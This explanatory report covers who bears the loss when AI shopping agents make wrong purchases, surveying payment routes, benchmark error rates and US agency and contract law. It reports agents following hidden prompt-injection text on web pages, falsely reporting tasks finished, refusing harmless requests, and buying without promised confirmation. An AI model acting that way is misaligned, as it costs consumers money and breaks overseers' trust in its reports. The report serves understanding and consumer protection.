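# Redress for consumers when AI agents make mistakes in transactions on their behalf

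## How AI agents shop, book and pay, and how a purchase goes wrong

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes steps for a person, such as ordering goods, booking travel or moving money, without the person directing each step. A chatbot can recommend a blender, but an agent can also add it to the cart, enter the address and pay. Agent providers, the companies that build or run the agents consumers use, include Meta, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon.

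Sometimes the agent buys something the consumer did not ask for. Redress means getting the consumer's money back, through a refund, a cancelled order, a reversed payment or compensation. Payment law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transaction, which is a payment made without the account holder's authority, usually by a thief with a copied card. In most agent mistakes, the consumer did allow the agent to pay, but it paid for the wrong thing, the wrong amount, the wrong date or the wrong seller. The rules against theft are poorly suited to these authorized but wrong transactions. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a consumer report by a Utah broadcaster, relays the banks' view that the customer may well have to bear such charges. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that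 Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects financial accounts, told a conference panel in June 2026 that liability for unintended purchases was "wide open right now", with companies negotiating it among themselves.

A consumer might ask an AI agent for a refundable hotel room under $400, and the agent might book a non-refundable one for $620. Another consumer might ask for one blender and get two of the wrong model, at $90 each.

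### Four ways for an agent to buy

An agent can spend a consumer's money in four main ways. These differ in whose payment credentials the agent uses, what the consumer sees before paying, and who the merchant of record is. The merchant of record is the seller named on the card charge and is responsible for refunds and disputes.

A consumer can buy without leaving a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The store makes its checkout available to the assistant through a shared technical standard, or protocol; OpenAI and Google each have one. The store remains the merchant of record. The consumer confirms a summary in the chat of the item, the total and the delivery terms, then pays with a card or wallet already on file. The store typically receives a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for that order. Stripe, a payments company, has announced a partnership with Google that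 lets businesses sell inside AI Mode and the Gemini app, following similar partnerships with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

This route has had an uneven start. Melissa Bridgeford, whose company Wizard Commerce also makes shopping agents, told the panel that Kahn covered that OpenAI had fumbled its first attempt, moving away from its Instant Checkout feature and losing early partners such as Walmart. But in *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count of orders on its own network, the fraud-prevention company Forter still attributed 18% of agent orders in the last week of November to ChatGPT's protocol checkout.

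Retailers run agents too. KSL's reporters tested an Amazon tool that watches a product's price and buys it once the price drops to a level the customer has chosen. Amazon charges the card in the customer's account, and the customer need not be looking at a screen at the time. Amazon's Buy for Me also lets customers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon. The customer confirms the order on an Amazon page, and Amazon passes the name, address and payment details to the outside store. That store makes the sale and is ordinarily the merchant of record, so a customer who thinks of the purchase as an Amazon order has to take any complaint to the store instead.

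Most of the autumn's growth came from agents that use an ordinary web browser. On Forter's network, the share of agent orders that went through stores' own pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% in the week of November 23. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, saying it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). When an agent fills in a store's pages, the store is the merchant of record, just as if the customer had typed the order.

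The credentials vary more on this route than on the others. The agent may work inside the consumer's own store account, and it may also pay through a digital wallet. Muse uses Link, Stripe's wallet. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with the method the consumer has saved in Link. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. The agent never handles the underlying card number.

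What the consumer sees also varies. Meta requires the user to approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the store and saved a card, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains, and the user can watch the browser session, take it over or stop it. Other set-ups involve much less checking. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's note on UK consumer law, describes users of OpenClaw, another personal agent, who give it a prepaid debit card to spend. Some consumers may let the agent buy on broad criteria and never approve the particular product. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013 require an online seller to state the product's main characteristics and total price directly before the consumer places the order, but no person reads this information when an agent buys without asking for approval.

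The remaining route skips the store's checkout. The consumer gives the agent their online banking username and password, or some other permission to start payments, and the agent sends the money. The transfer has a payee but no merchant of record, which is a card payment term. To the bank, the session looks like a customer who has signed in correctly. The consumer may see nothing before the money is sent, depending on how the agent works and whether the bank asks for a confirmation code. Several large US banks have begun to block such access or rewrite their terms about it, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which retells a report in *Wired*.

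Consumers will probably complain before they work all this out. Matt Maher, who runs the technology research firm M7 Innovations, gave Kahn's panel the example of an agent that buys an unwanted blazer from the Gap. Maher said he would complain to the Gap and expect a refund, regardless of the store's terms and conditions.

### Where the money goes

To pay for the hotel room by credit card, the agent enters the card details on the hotel's booking page and submits the order. Because the hotel charges the card, it is the merchant of record. If the agent had used an online travel site that charges the card itself, the travel site would be the merchant of record. The bank that handles the hotel's card sales asks the card network to approve a $620 payment. The network is a company such as Visa or Mastercard, whose rules link sellers' banks with the banks that give consumers their cards. It forwards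 the request to the bank that issued the consumer's card, known as the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that enough credit remains and that the payment does not look like fraud, and it replies within a few seconds. The hotel then confirms the booking.

The money moves later. The hotel submits the final charge, the issuer pays the hotel's bank through the network, and the hotel receives the $620 less fees. The charge appears on the consumer's next statement under the hotel's name. If the consumer disputes it and wins, the issuer reverses the payment along the same chain, a process called a chargeback.

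The approval request includes the amount and the seller's identity, but usually not the consumer's instruction, so the issuer cannot tell that this consumer wanted a refundable room under $400. Payment limits can block a purchase that is too expensive, but not one that is wrong in other ways. A virtual card with a $400 limit would have stopped the $620 booking but allowed a non-refundable room at $390. GeekRadar gives a similar example of shoes bought at the right price in the wrong size, where the total looks plausible. Mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the consumer allowed an agent to buy, are one attempt to solve this problem.

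Now suppose that the $180 for the two blenders leaves the consumer's bank account directly:

1. The agent signs in to the online bank, enters the shop's account details and the amount, and submits the payment.
2. The consumer's bank checks the login and the balance, perhaps asks for a one-time code, and takes $180 from the account.
3. The bank sends the payment through a system that connects banks. In the United States this may be the automated clearing house, which processes payments in batches and often takes a business day or more, or an instant network such as FedNow, which finishes in seconds.
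4. The shop's bank adds the money to the shop's account.

A shop can also start the payment by having its bank collect the $180 with the customer's permission. Either way, the payment bypasses the card networks, so their chargeback rules do not apply. On an instant network, a completed payment is final. The customer's bank can ask for the money back, but the shop does not have to agree.

### What goes wrong, and whose error it is

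The same bad purchase can have quite different causes. The table runs the two invented cases through seven of them.

| Cause | How it could happen | Whose error |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The agent drops the condition "refundable", or picks the wrong blender model | The agent's |
| Limit exceeded | The agent books at $620 against a limit of $400 | The agent's |
| Duplicate order | The checkout page stalls, the agent submits the order again, and two blenders arrive | The agent's, at times with a faulty store page |
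| Literal compliance with a vague request | The consumer asks for "a blender" and gets one too small to be of use | The agent's in part |
| Deception by a seller or web page | The booking page describes a non-refundable room as refundable | Seller fraud, or fraud by whoever planted the false text |
| Stolen access | A thief takes over the agent, or the logins it uses, and books a room | Ordinary fraud |
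| Fault of the seller | The agent orders one blender of the right model, and the warehouse ships two of another | The seller's |

A seller who ships the wrong goods owes the buyer the same remedy whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. But when an agent misreads instructions, exceeds its limits or places a duplicate order, the seller delivers exactly what was ordered and the payment goes through correctly. Only the agent provider contributes to the error. These are the clearest examples of authorized but wrong transactions.

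Fault is harder to assign when the consumer's request is vague. CMS gives the example of a consumer who asks for a blue men's T-shirt in size XL, from any store, for between £30 and £40. An agent could meet all of those conditions with a shirt that the consumer would never have chosen. It seems wrong to call that a malfunction, but it also seems wrong to blame the consumer entirely, because agent providers promise customers that a short request is enough, and a human assistant might have sent a photograph first. The hotel room raises no such doubt, because the consumer stated both the price and the refund condition.

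A web page can deceive an AI agent in ways that would also fool a person, or in ways that work only on agents. If the page labels a non-refundable room as refundable, a human reader would have booked it too, and the seller is at fault. But a page can also contain text that is invisible to people and that an agent may follow as though its user had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The person who planted the text has committed the fraud, but it works only because the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, and the provider is responsible for fixing that weakness. Dishonest sellers may be numerous. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ami Badani, the marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, cited an article that counted 4,000 new shopping websites in eight days of November and attributed one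 in five to scammers. The figure is third-hand and at best a rough indication.

The agent provider may also have a stake in the sale. CMS argues that, under UK law, a provider engages in a misleading practice if its agent recommends a product without disclosing that the seller paid for the promotion, and the omission sways the average consumer's decision to buy. CMS takes the same view of an agent that invents product details or gets the consumer's instructions wrong.

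Norman Menz of the security company Flare told Kahn's panel that criminals can use stolen access in two ways. They can hijack a consumer's legitimate agent, or they can set up their own agents with stolen identities and card numbers. The second method is card theft with better tools. A hijacked agent is harder for its owner to deal with, because the owner gave it permission to pay and now has to show that someone else placed the order.

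The cause is hard to prove for every case in the table. A wrong blender looks the same whether the agent ordered it by mistake or the warehouse shipped it by mistake. The order confirmation distinguishes between those two causes, but it doesn't show whether the agent misread a clear request or the consumer made a poor one. Showing that requires an audit log, a time-stamped record of the instructions the agent received and the steps it took. Muse keeps a log of actions and permissions, according to GeekRadar.

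### How far agent buying has spread

Agents still make very few purchases. Lichtenberg reports that Ndidi Oteh, who heads the consultancy Accenture Song, put their share of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 at under 1%. Data from payment and fraud-prevention companies are consistent with that estimate. Accertify found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample but had made well under 1% of the purchases. Adyen put agents' share of the transactions it processed that weekend at less than 0.5%. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe had $20 million in agent orders, equal to about 0.05% of its $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. These shares may differ because each company sees only its own customers.

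Larger published figures mostly measure general use of AI in shopping or trust in AI agents, rather than purchases that agents make. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports that the National Retail Federation expected 59% of consumers to use AI for their holiday shopping, and Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) recorded a 91% rise in AI traffic to retail sites. Both figures include people who ask a chatbot for advice and then buy for themselves. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. In Accenture's survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent over their best friend to make a purchase for them, yet only 9% were open to fully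 autonomous shopping.

Purchases by AI agents have grown fast from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November, and it had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early that month, according to Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. Oteh, of Accenture Song, expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027, though the firm advises companies on this change and has reason to be optimistic. The size of agents' orders matters as much for redress as their number, because larger orders mean that an agent's mistake tends to cost more than an ordinary shopping mistake. The average agent order on Forter's network this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases,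 and agents' travel orders averaged $509 over the preceding 90 days.

Some sellers refuse outside agents. Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from the Muse assistant entirely, then blocked Muse from its store in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it runs its own shopping agents and would rather keep the customer relationship. United Airlines has announced that it will limit ticket purchases by AI, The Korea Daily reports. Amazon had already sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over the shopping agent in its Comet browser, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer has the same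 right to be in the store as the customer does.

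## How often agents make buying mistakes

Nobody seems to have published how often AI agents make mistakes when ordinary people shop with them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give an agent a task and real or pretend money, then check what it does. In the newest test of payments, the three best models made no payment errors in 80 tasks, while other models from some of the same companies often made them. Agents do much worse on complicated bookings and on live websites, although many of those failures leave the consumer with no purchase.

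### Paying the right price, once

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a wallet of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and 80 tasks that involved buying financial data within a budget. The payments were real, but the researchers simulated the sellers. Some sellers were dishonest and might quote more than their listed price, ask for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, or deliver the wrong data.

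Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. In 119 of these, or about one in eight of all runs, the agent made at least one payment or budget error. Results varied widely by model. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without such an error. GPT-6 Astra completed all 26 of the tasks built around dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna completed two.

Two simple tricks, overcharging and charging twice, accounted for 79% of the recorded scams. Agents accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 encounters and paid a repeat charge in 52 of 108. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it faced, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A consumer whose agent made this mistake might pay twice for one hotel room. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents check their receipts and the listed price before paying, which could prevent both mistakes.

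A failed task in this experiment can involve a trivial loss. In one example, both Claude models had made 12 purchases when a seller asked to be paid again for a document. Opus declined, bought the document from another seller for a cent, and passed. Sonnet paid the extra tenth of a cent and failed, even though it spent less in total.

The results are better evidence of which models are easy to cheat than of how often a shopper would lose money. About a third of the tasks contained deliberate traps, which is surely more than a consumer meets at ordinary stores. Each model tried each task only once, and the agents bought data, so they could not get a size or delivery date wrong. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the agents to their models.

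### Orders, bookings and live websites

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 customer-service tasks, with 20 attempts at each task. A simulated customer might ask the agent to refund part of an order or move a booking. The agent had to find the right record, follow the company's policy and make the change. It passed only if the company's database ended up with every required change and no others. These agents work for the seller, so the results are only indirect evidence about consumers' own agents, though the two need many of the same skills.

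Agents handled retail tasks better than bookings. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of its retail attempts and 50% of its booking attempts. Kimi K3 had the best retail score, at 82%, and GPT-5.4 had the best booking score, at 68%. Booking tasks needed about nine actions on average, twice as many as retail tasks, and came with a policy of nearly 3,700 words, compared with fewer than 1,000 for retail.

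Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models and found that many looked like successes. In 67%, the agent had changed at least one record, seen no error in its last step and reported the task finished. In 43%, the database contained an unwanted change. A consumer in that position would probably learn of the mistake from the parcel or the card statement, after part of the cancellation period had passed.

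*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tests agents on filling a shopping cart, which is closer to what a consumer's agent does. The agents run on models that anyone can download, and they produced exactly the right cart in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-35B found the largest share of the wanted items, 85%, but about one in nine items in its carts did not belong there. These models are small, and companies that sell shopping agents mostly use stronger ones, so the figures are more relevant to people who run an agent on their own computer.

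Live websites are even harder for agents. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases and reservations, across 144 real sites, and blocked the final submission so that no order went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks. No model completed more than 31% of the travel tasks. All eight models have been superseded since the test in April 2026, so current agents probably do better.

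GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of these tasks but averaged 65% across the customer-service tasks that Li and colleagues set. Much of the gap comes from obstacles that a simulated store doesn't have. Sites blocked the agents as suspected bots, and some agents refused harmless requests or stopped before the last step. In those cases the consumer has wasted some time but has no charge to dispute, so a 33% success rate doesn't mean that agents made bad purchases in the other 67% of tasks.

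Sometimes a website omits facts the agent needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) opens with an agent that must book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page gives a nightly rate and says it includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax, so no agent could tell from that page whether the stay fits the budget. A careful agent would stop and ask, while one that guessed might produce the same overcharge as one that ignored the limit.

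### Choices that sellers and page layout can sway

An agent can also follow every instruction and still choose badly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that showed eight products and asked agents to buy one. When the request named a budget, a color or a brand, the newest models at the time made almost no errors. They did worse when they had to notice the better deal themselves. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest about 9% of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in about 29% of trials.

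The researchers then shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories. They fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has an appeal *U<sub>j</sub>*, the sum of separate contributions from its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The agent picks product *j* with probability

exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*),

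where the sum runs over all eight products. A contribution of β therefore multiplies a product's chance, relative to an otherwise identical rival, by e<sup>β</sup>. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row contributed 1.224, so it was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

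Sellers can exploit such habits. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite a product's description, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. Newer models can still be influenced in this way. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), which covers models up to Gemini 3 Pro, claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut the accuracy of shopping choices by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an experiment called ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages caused large, predictable shifts in agents' choices.

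Agents can also buy too hastily. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, mostly restaurants and building contractors, with an AI agent for each. It measured the benefit of a purchase as the value of having the customer's need met, minus the price, and counted a purchase that missed any requirement as a loss of the full price. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. Customers' total benefit fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes bought things without any criteria for selecting them.

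The study also tested manipulation using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rival restaurants, and hidden commands made to look like system instructions. Bansal and colleagues report weaknesses across the models they tested, all of which are now at least a year old.

Consumers would find it hard to get their money back for most of these poor choices. For example, an agent asked for "a blender" might buy the one in the top row when a better one is directly below it. The blender works and its price matches the listing, and the consumer may never know there was a better one.

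Going over budget is a much easier mistake to recognize. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle with one another over 50 real products, from electronics to houses, for up to 30 rounds. Each buying agent had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. The share of deals over budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, and with budgets that low, the right choice was often not to buy.

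With generous budgets, the problem was overpaying. Some agents disclosed their limit when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Others stopped bargaining once the offer was within budget. Zhu and colleagues found that the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest.

Agents seem to have become better at staying within budget since then. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, seven of the 12 models completed all 27 budget-focused tasks. Those tasks did not involve haggling, so the results are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones.

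### One purchase against fifty

A consumer who uses an agent all year cares about more than its average. Suppose that an agent gets 98% of purchases right, and that each purchase is independent of the others. The chance that 50 purchases all go right is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%.

At 99% it is still about 40%. To bring it down to 5%, the agent must get 99.9% of purchases right.

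Existing tests are too small to show whether any model is that good. A score of 79 successes in 80 tasks is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 93% to nearly 100%. At 93%, an agent would almost certainly make a mistake within 50 purchases, while at the top of the range it might never make any.

Researchers have tried to measure repeated success directly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task *k* times out of *k*. If an agent succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts, the usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

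C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts has an average of 75%, but its pass^8 is only about 5%.

The τ-bench tasks are conversations with simulated customers of a store and an airline. *CAST* (2026) counts 115 retail tasks, covering requests such as cancellations, returns and exchanges. In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and in retail it succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task less than 25% of the time (its pass^8 score). A year later, on 50 of the airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for GPT-5. Both are average scores with one agent set-up, so they don't show how much success across repeated attempts at the same task had improved.

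The newer customer-service test by Li and colleagues does, because each model attempted each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed every time | Tasks completed sometimes | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

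Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average success rate, but Opus succeeded on every attempt at almost twice as many tasks. Opus and GPT-6 Astra each tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so a consumer could learn which jobs to give them. Kimi K3 completed nearly every task at least once but few of them reliably, so a successful first order is weak evidence that it will get the next one right.

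The table also shows a limit of the 64% figure, which assumes that mistakes are independent. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success at every attempt on every task, it would complete about 0.03% of tasks 20 times in a row. It actually completed 48% of them, because its failures cluster on particular tasks. Shopping mistakes may cluster too. In an extreme case, an agent could be right 98% of the time because it handles 98% of customers' regular orders perfectly and gets the other 2% wrong every week. The 64% figure is a better guide for someone who buys 50 quite different things.

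### Mistakes with real purchases

The best-known real case happened in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery charges and a tip, without checking with him first, although OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything. The case shows that such mistakes can happen outside a laboratory, but it involved a journalist trying out a new product, and the models behind agents have changed several times since.

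Surveys cover more people but mostly concern AI advice. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest. People also reject most of what they see on a store's shelves, so this isn't an error rate, but it does suggest that an agent that bought its own first suggestion without asking would often disappoint. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes a survey that found some shoppers regret purchases they made themselves on AI advice.

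Complaint and dispute records would be better evidence, but regulators, banks and card networks do not appear to publish a count of disputes over agent purchases. One difficulty is that banks may not see what the shopper told the agent, a problem panelists discussed at a November conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If a bank can't recognize an agent's mistake, it will probably file the dispute with all the others. Agents also make well under 1% of purchases, so even a high error rate would barely change the total number of disputes.

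Sellers are preparing for disputes anyway. Shopify, whose software runs online stores, announced on November 25 that it now gives merchants more evidence to use in chargebacks on agent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). The announcement suggests that Shopify expects such disputes or already sees some, but it doesn't include how many. Forecasts from companies that sell dispute services can't reliably supply that number, because those companies gain customers when merchants expect more disputes.

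Even a good count of disputes would miss many mistakes. Some people keep the wrong item because returning it is too much trouble. Others send it back, and the store records an ordinary return. For the same reason, nobody can say what share of consumers get their money back after an agent's mistake. Agent providers are probably in the best position to count mistakes, since some, including Meta, log what their agents do. But a provider might not learn of a refund the customer later arranged with the store.

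## Whether the consumer is bound by what the agent did

Under current US law, the consumer whose agent booked the $620 non-refundable hotel room, instead of a refundable one under $400, probably has a contract with the hotel, because the law treats the agent as the consumer's tool and the booking as the consumer's own act. If so, the hotel can keep the money unless the consumer has some other ground for a refund, such as a statutory right to cancel. The consumer will want to argue that they never agreed to the booking. If that argument succeeded, there would be no contract, and the hotel would ordinarily have to return the $620. Whether the payment was "unauthorized" is a separate question, since payment law has its own definition of that word.

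### If a human assistant had booked the room

Courts have long dealt with people who overstep when acting for someone else. A legal agent is a person or firm that can act for another, called the principal, and legally bind them. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, set out the US rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency in 2006. Courts often follow it, though they don't have to.

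Suppose the consumer had sent a human assistant to book the room. The assistant has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the consumer has said or done, that the consumer wants them to make this booking. *The Next AI Frontier*, a note on agent purchases by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two tickets to a particular concert for up to $400 each, from implied authority, such as a standing request for the usual groceries every Sunday, which leaves some choices to the assistant. An assistant told to book a refundable room for under $400 cannot reasonably believe that the consumer wants a non-refundable room for $620. But an assistant told only to buy a blender has authority to buy any sensible one, so a consumer who gives vague instructions bears the risk of disliking the result.

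Even without actual authority, the assistant can bind the consumer through apparent authority if the hotel reasonably believes, because of something the consumer said or did, that the assistant has authority. The assistant's own assurance that "my boss is fine with this" is not enough. If the assistant has booked rooms there for years and the consumer has always paid, the hotel can hold the consumer to the $620 booking. The $400 limit makes no difference because the hotel never heard about it.

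The consumer can also approve the booking afterwards. This is called ratification, and it makes the contract binding as if the assistant had been authorized all along. A consumer can ratify through conduct, for example by staying in the room knowing the price. Keeping and using the blender usually counts as well. Staying silent for weeks can also count if a person who objected would have spoken up. But the consumer must know the important facts, so someone who checks in without having seen the price has not yet ratified the booking. The consumer must also accept or reject each transaction as a whole. If the assistant bought two blenders in one order, the consumer can't accept only one, but if it placed two orders, the consumer can accept one and reject the other.

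A legal agent who acts without actual authority is liable for the consequences. If the hotel can hold the consumer to the booking through apparent authority, the consumer can recover the loss from the assistant, who had a duty to follow instructions. If the assistant had neither actual nor apparent authority, the consumer owes nothing and the hotel can sue the assistant. Anyone who claims to contract for someone else implicitly promises that they have the power to do so, and damages for breaking that promise include the profit the hotel expected. The loss should therefore fall on the assistant, unless the consumer ratifies the booking or the assistant can't pay.

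### Why the law treats software as a tool

None of this applies directly to an AI agent, because agency in the Restatement is a relationship between persons. The principal agrees that the legal agent will act for them and under their control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. A computer program can't consent or owe a duty. The Restatement therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and adds that a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court.

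As a result, the consumer loses both the argument that the agent had no authority and the protection of a legal agent's duties. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the booking counts as the consumer's own act, much as if they had clicked the button themselves. A human assistant would owe the consumer reasonable care, obedience to instructions and loyalty, which rules out secret commissions from the hotel, but software owes none of these duties. If a human buyer told the seller a client's budget and then overpaid, as some AI agents did in tests by Zhu and colleagues, the client could sue for breach of duty.

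The company behind the agent, however, is a legal person and could be the consumer's legal agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, advise providers to think carefully about whether they are acting as their customers' legal agents, because that role carries fiduciary duties. A court would look at the actual relationship as well as the label in the terms of service. If the provider were the consumer's legal agent, the consumer could argue that it had exceeded the limits of its authority. What the provider might owe the consumer in damages is a separate matter.

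Some scholars would apply agency law to AI agents by analogy, without treating the software as a person. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), observe that computer scientists and lawyers face the same problem, because nobody can give complete instructions. Both fields have methods to ensure that an agent does what its principal wants and no more. The law also has rules about loyalty and about the third parties an agent deals with, and Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected both subjects. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends the analogy by proposing technical ways for users to prove what they have authorized an AI agent to do, so that sellers rely less on appearances and acts are less likely to be attributed to the wrong person. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), a law review article, uses the analogy to decide who should be liable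 for harm that AI systems cause.

Opponents reply that the analogy is unnecessary because current AI systems have no true autonomy, and courts can resolve questions of contract and injury by treating the system's acts as extensions of its user's acts. That approach is simpler and avoids the oddity of an "agent" with no money and nothing to lose. But it works best for tools whose behavior the user can predict, such as a thermostat, and a consumer cannot check in advance whether an AI agent will overlook the word "refundable".

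The analogy might also help consumers less than its supporters hope. A consumer who gives an AI agent their name, card and hotel login has given the hotel good reason to think the booking is genuine. A court might well hold the consumer to the $620 under apparent authority, or under estoppel, a related rule for people who carelessly let others rely on a false impression. The consumer could then recover the money from a human assistant, but not from a program.

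Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems. For now, the main US rules are in two statutes written for much simpler programs.

### The US statutes on electronic contracts

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action, or respond to one, without review by an individual. An electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comments describe it as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they suggested that courts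 could interpret the definition accordingly.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract. The section rules out the argument that no contract exists because no human read the hotel's page. However, it only allows such a contract to exist, and section 9 connects the contract to a particular person. *Anumati* (2026), a technical paper on consent between AI agents, therefore goes slightly too far when it describes section 14 as binding the human principal even without their awareness.

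Under section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A seller can prove this in any way, including by showing that a reliable login procedure was in place. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The $620 booking is therefore attributable to the consumer, but a booking made by a thief using the consumer's login is not. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the consumer's own agent placed the order, but on a stranger's instructions. Even when an order is attributable to the consumer, its legal effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, which leaves some room for argument.

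The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise bars denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person to be bound. Congress didn't say when an action is attributable, so a court in New York, which has not adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, must look to other law.

Section 10 of the uniform act does contain a right to undo mistakes. In New Jersey's version, an individual can avoid the effect of an electronic record that resulted from an error the individual made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The standard case is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a store's website and never sees a confirmation screen. Under the text adopted by Minnesota, the shopper must promptly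 tell the seller about the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used them or received any benefit from them. The seller cannot exclude this right in its terms and conditions.

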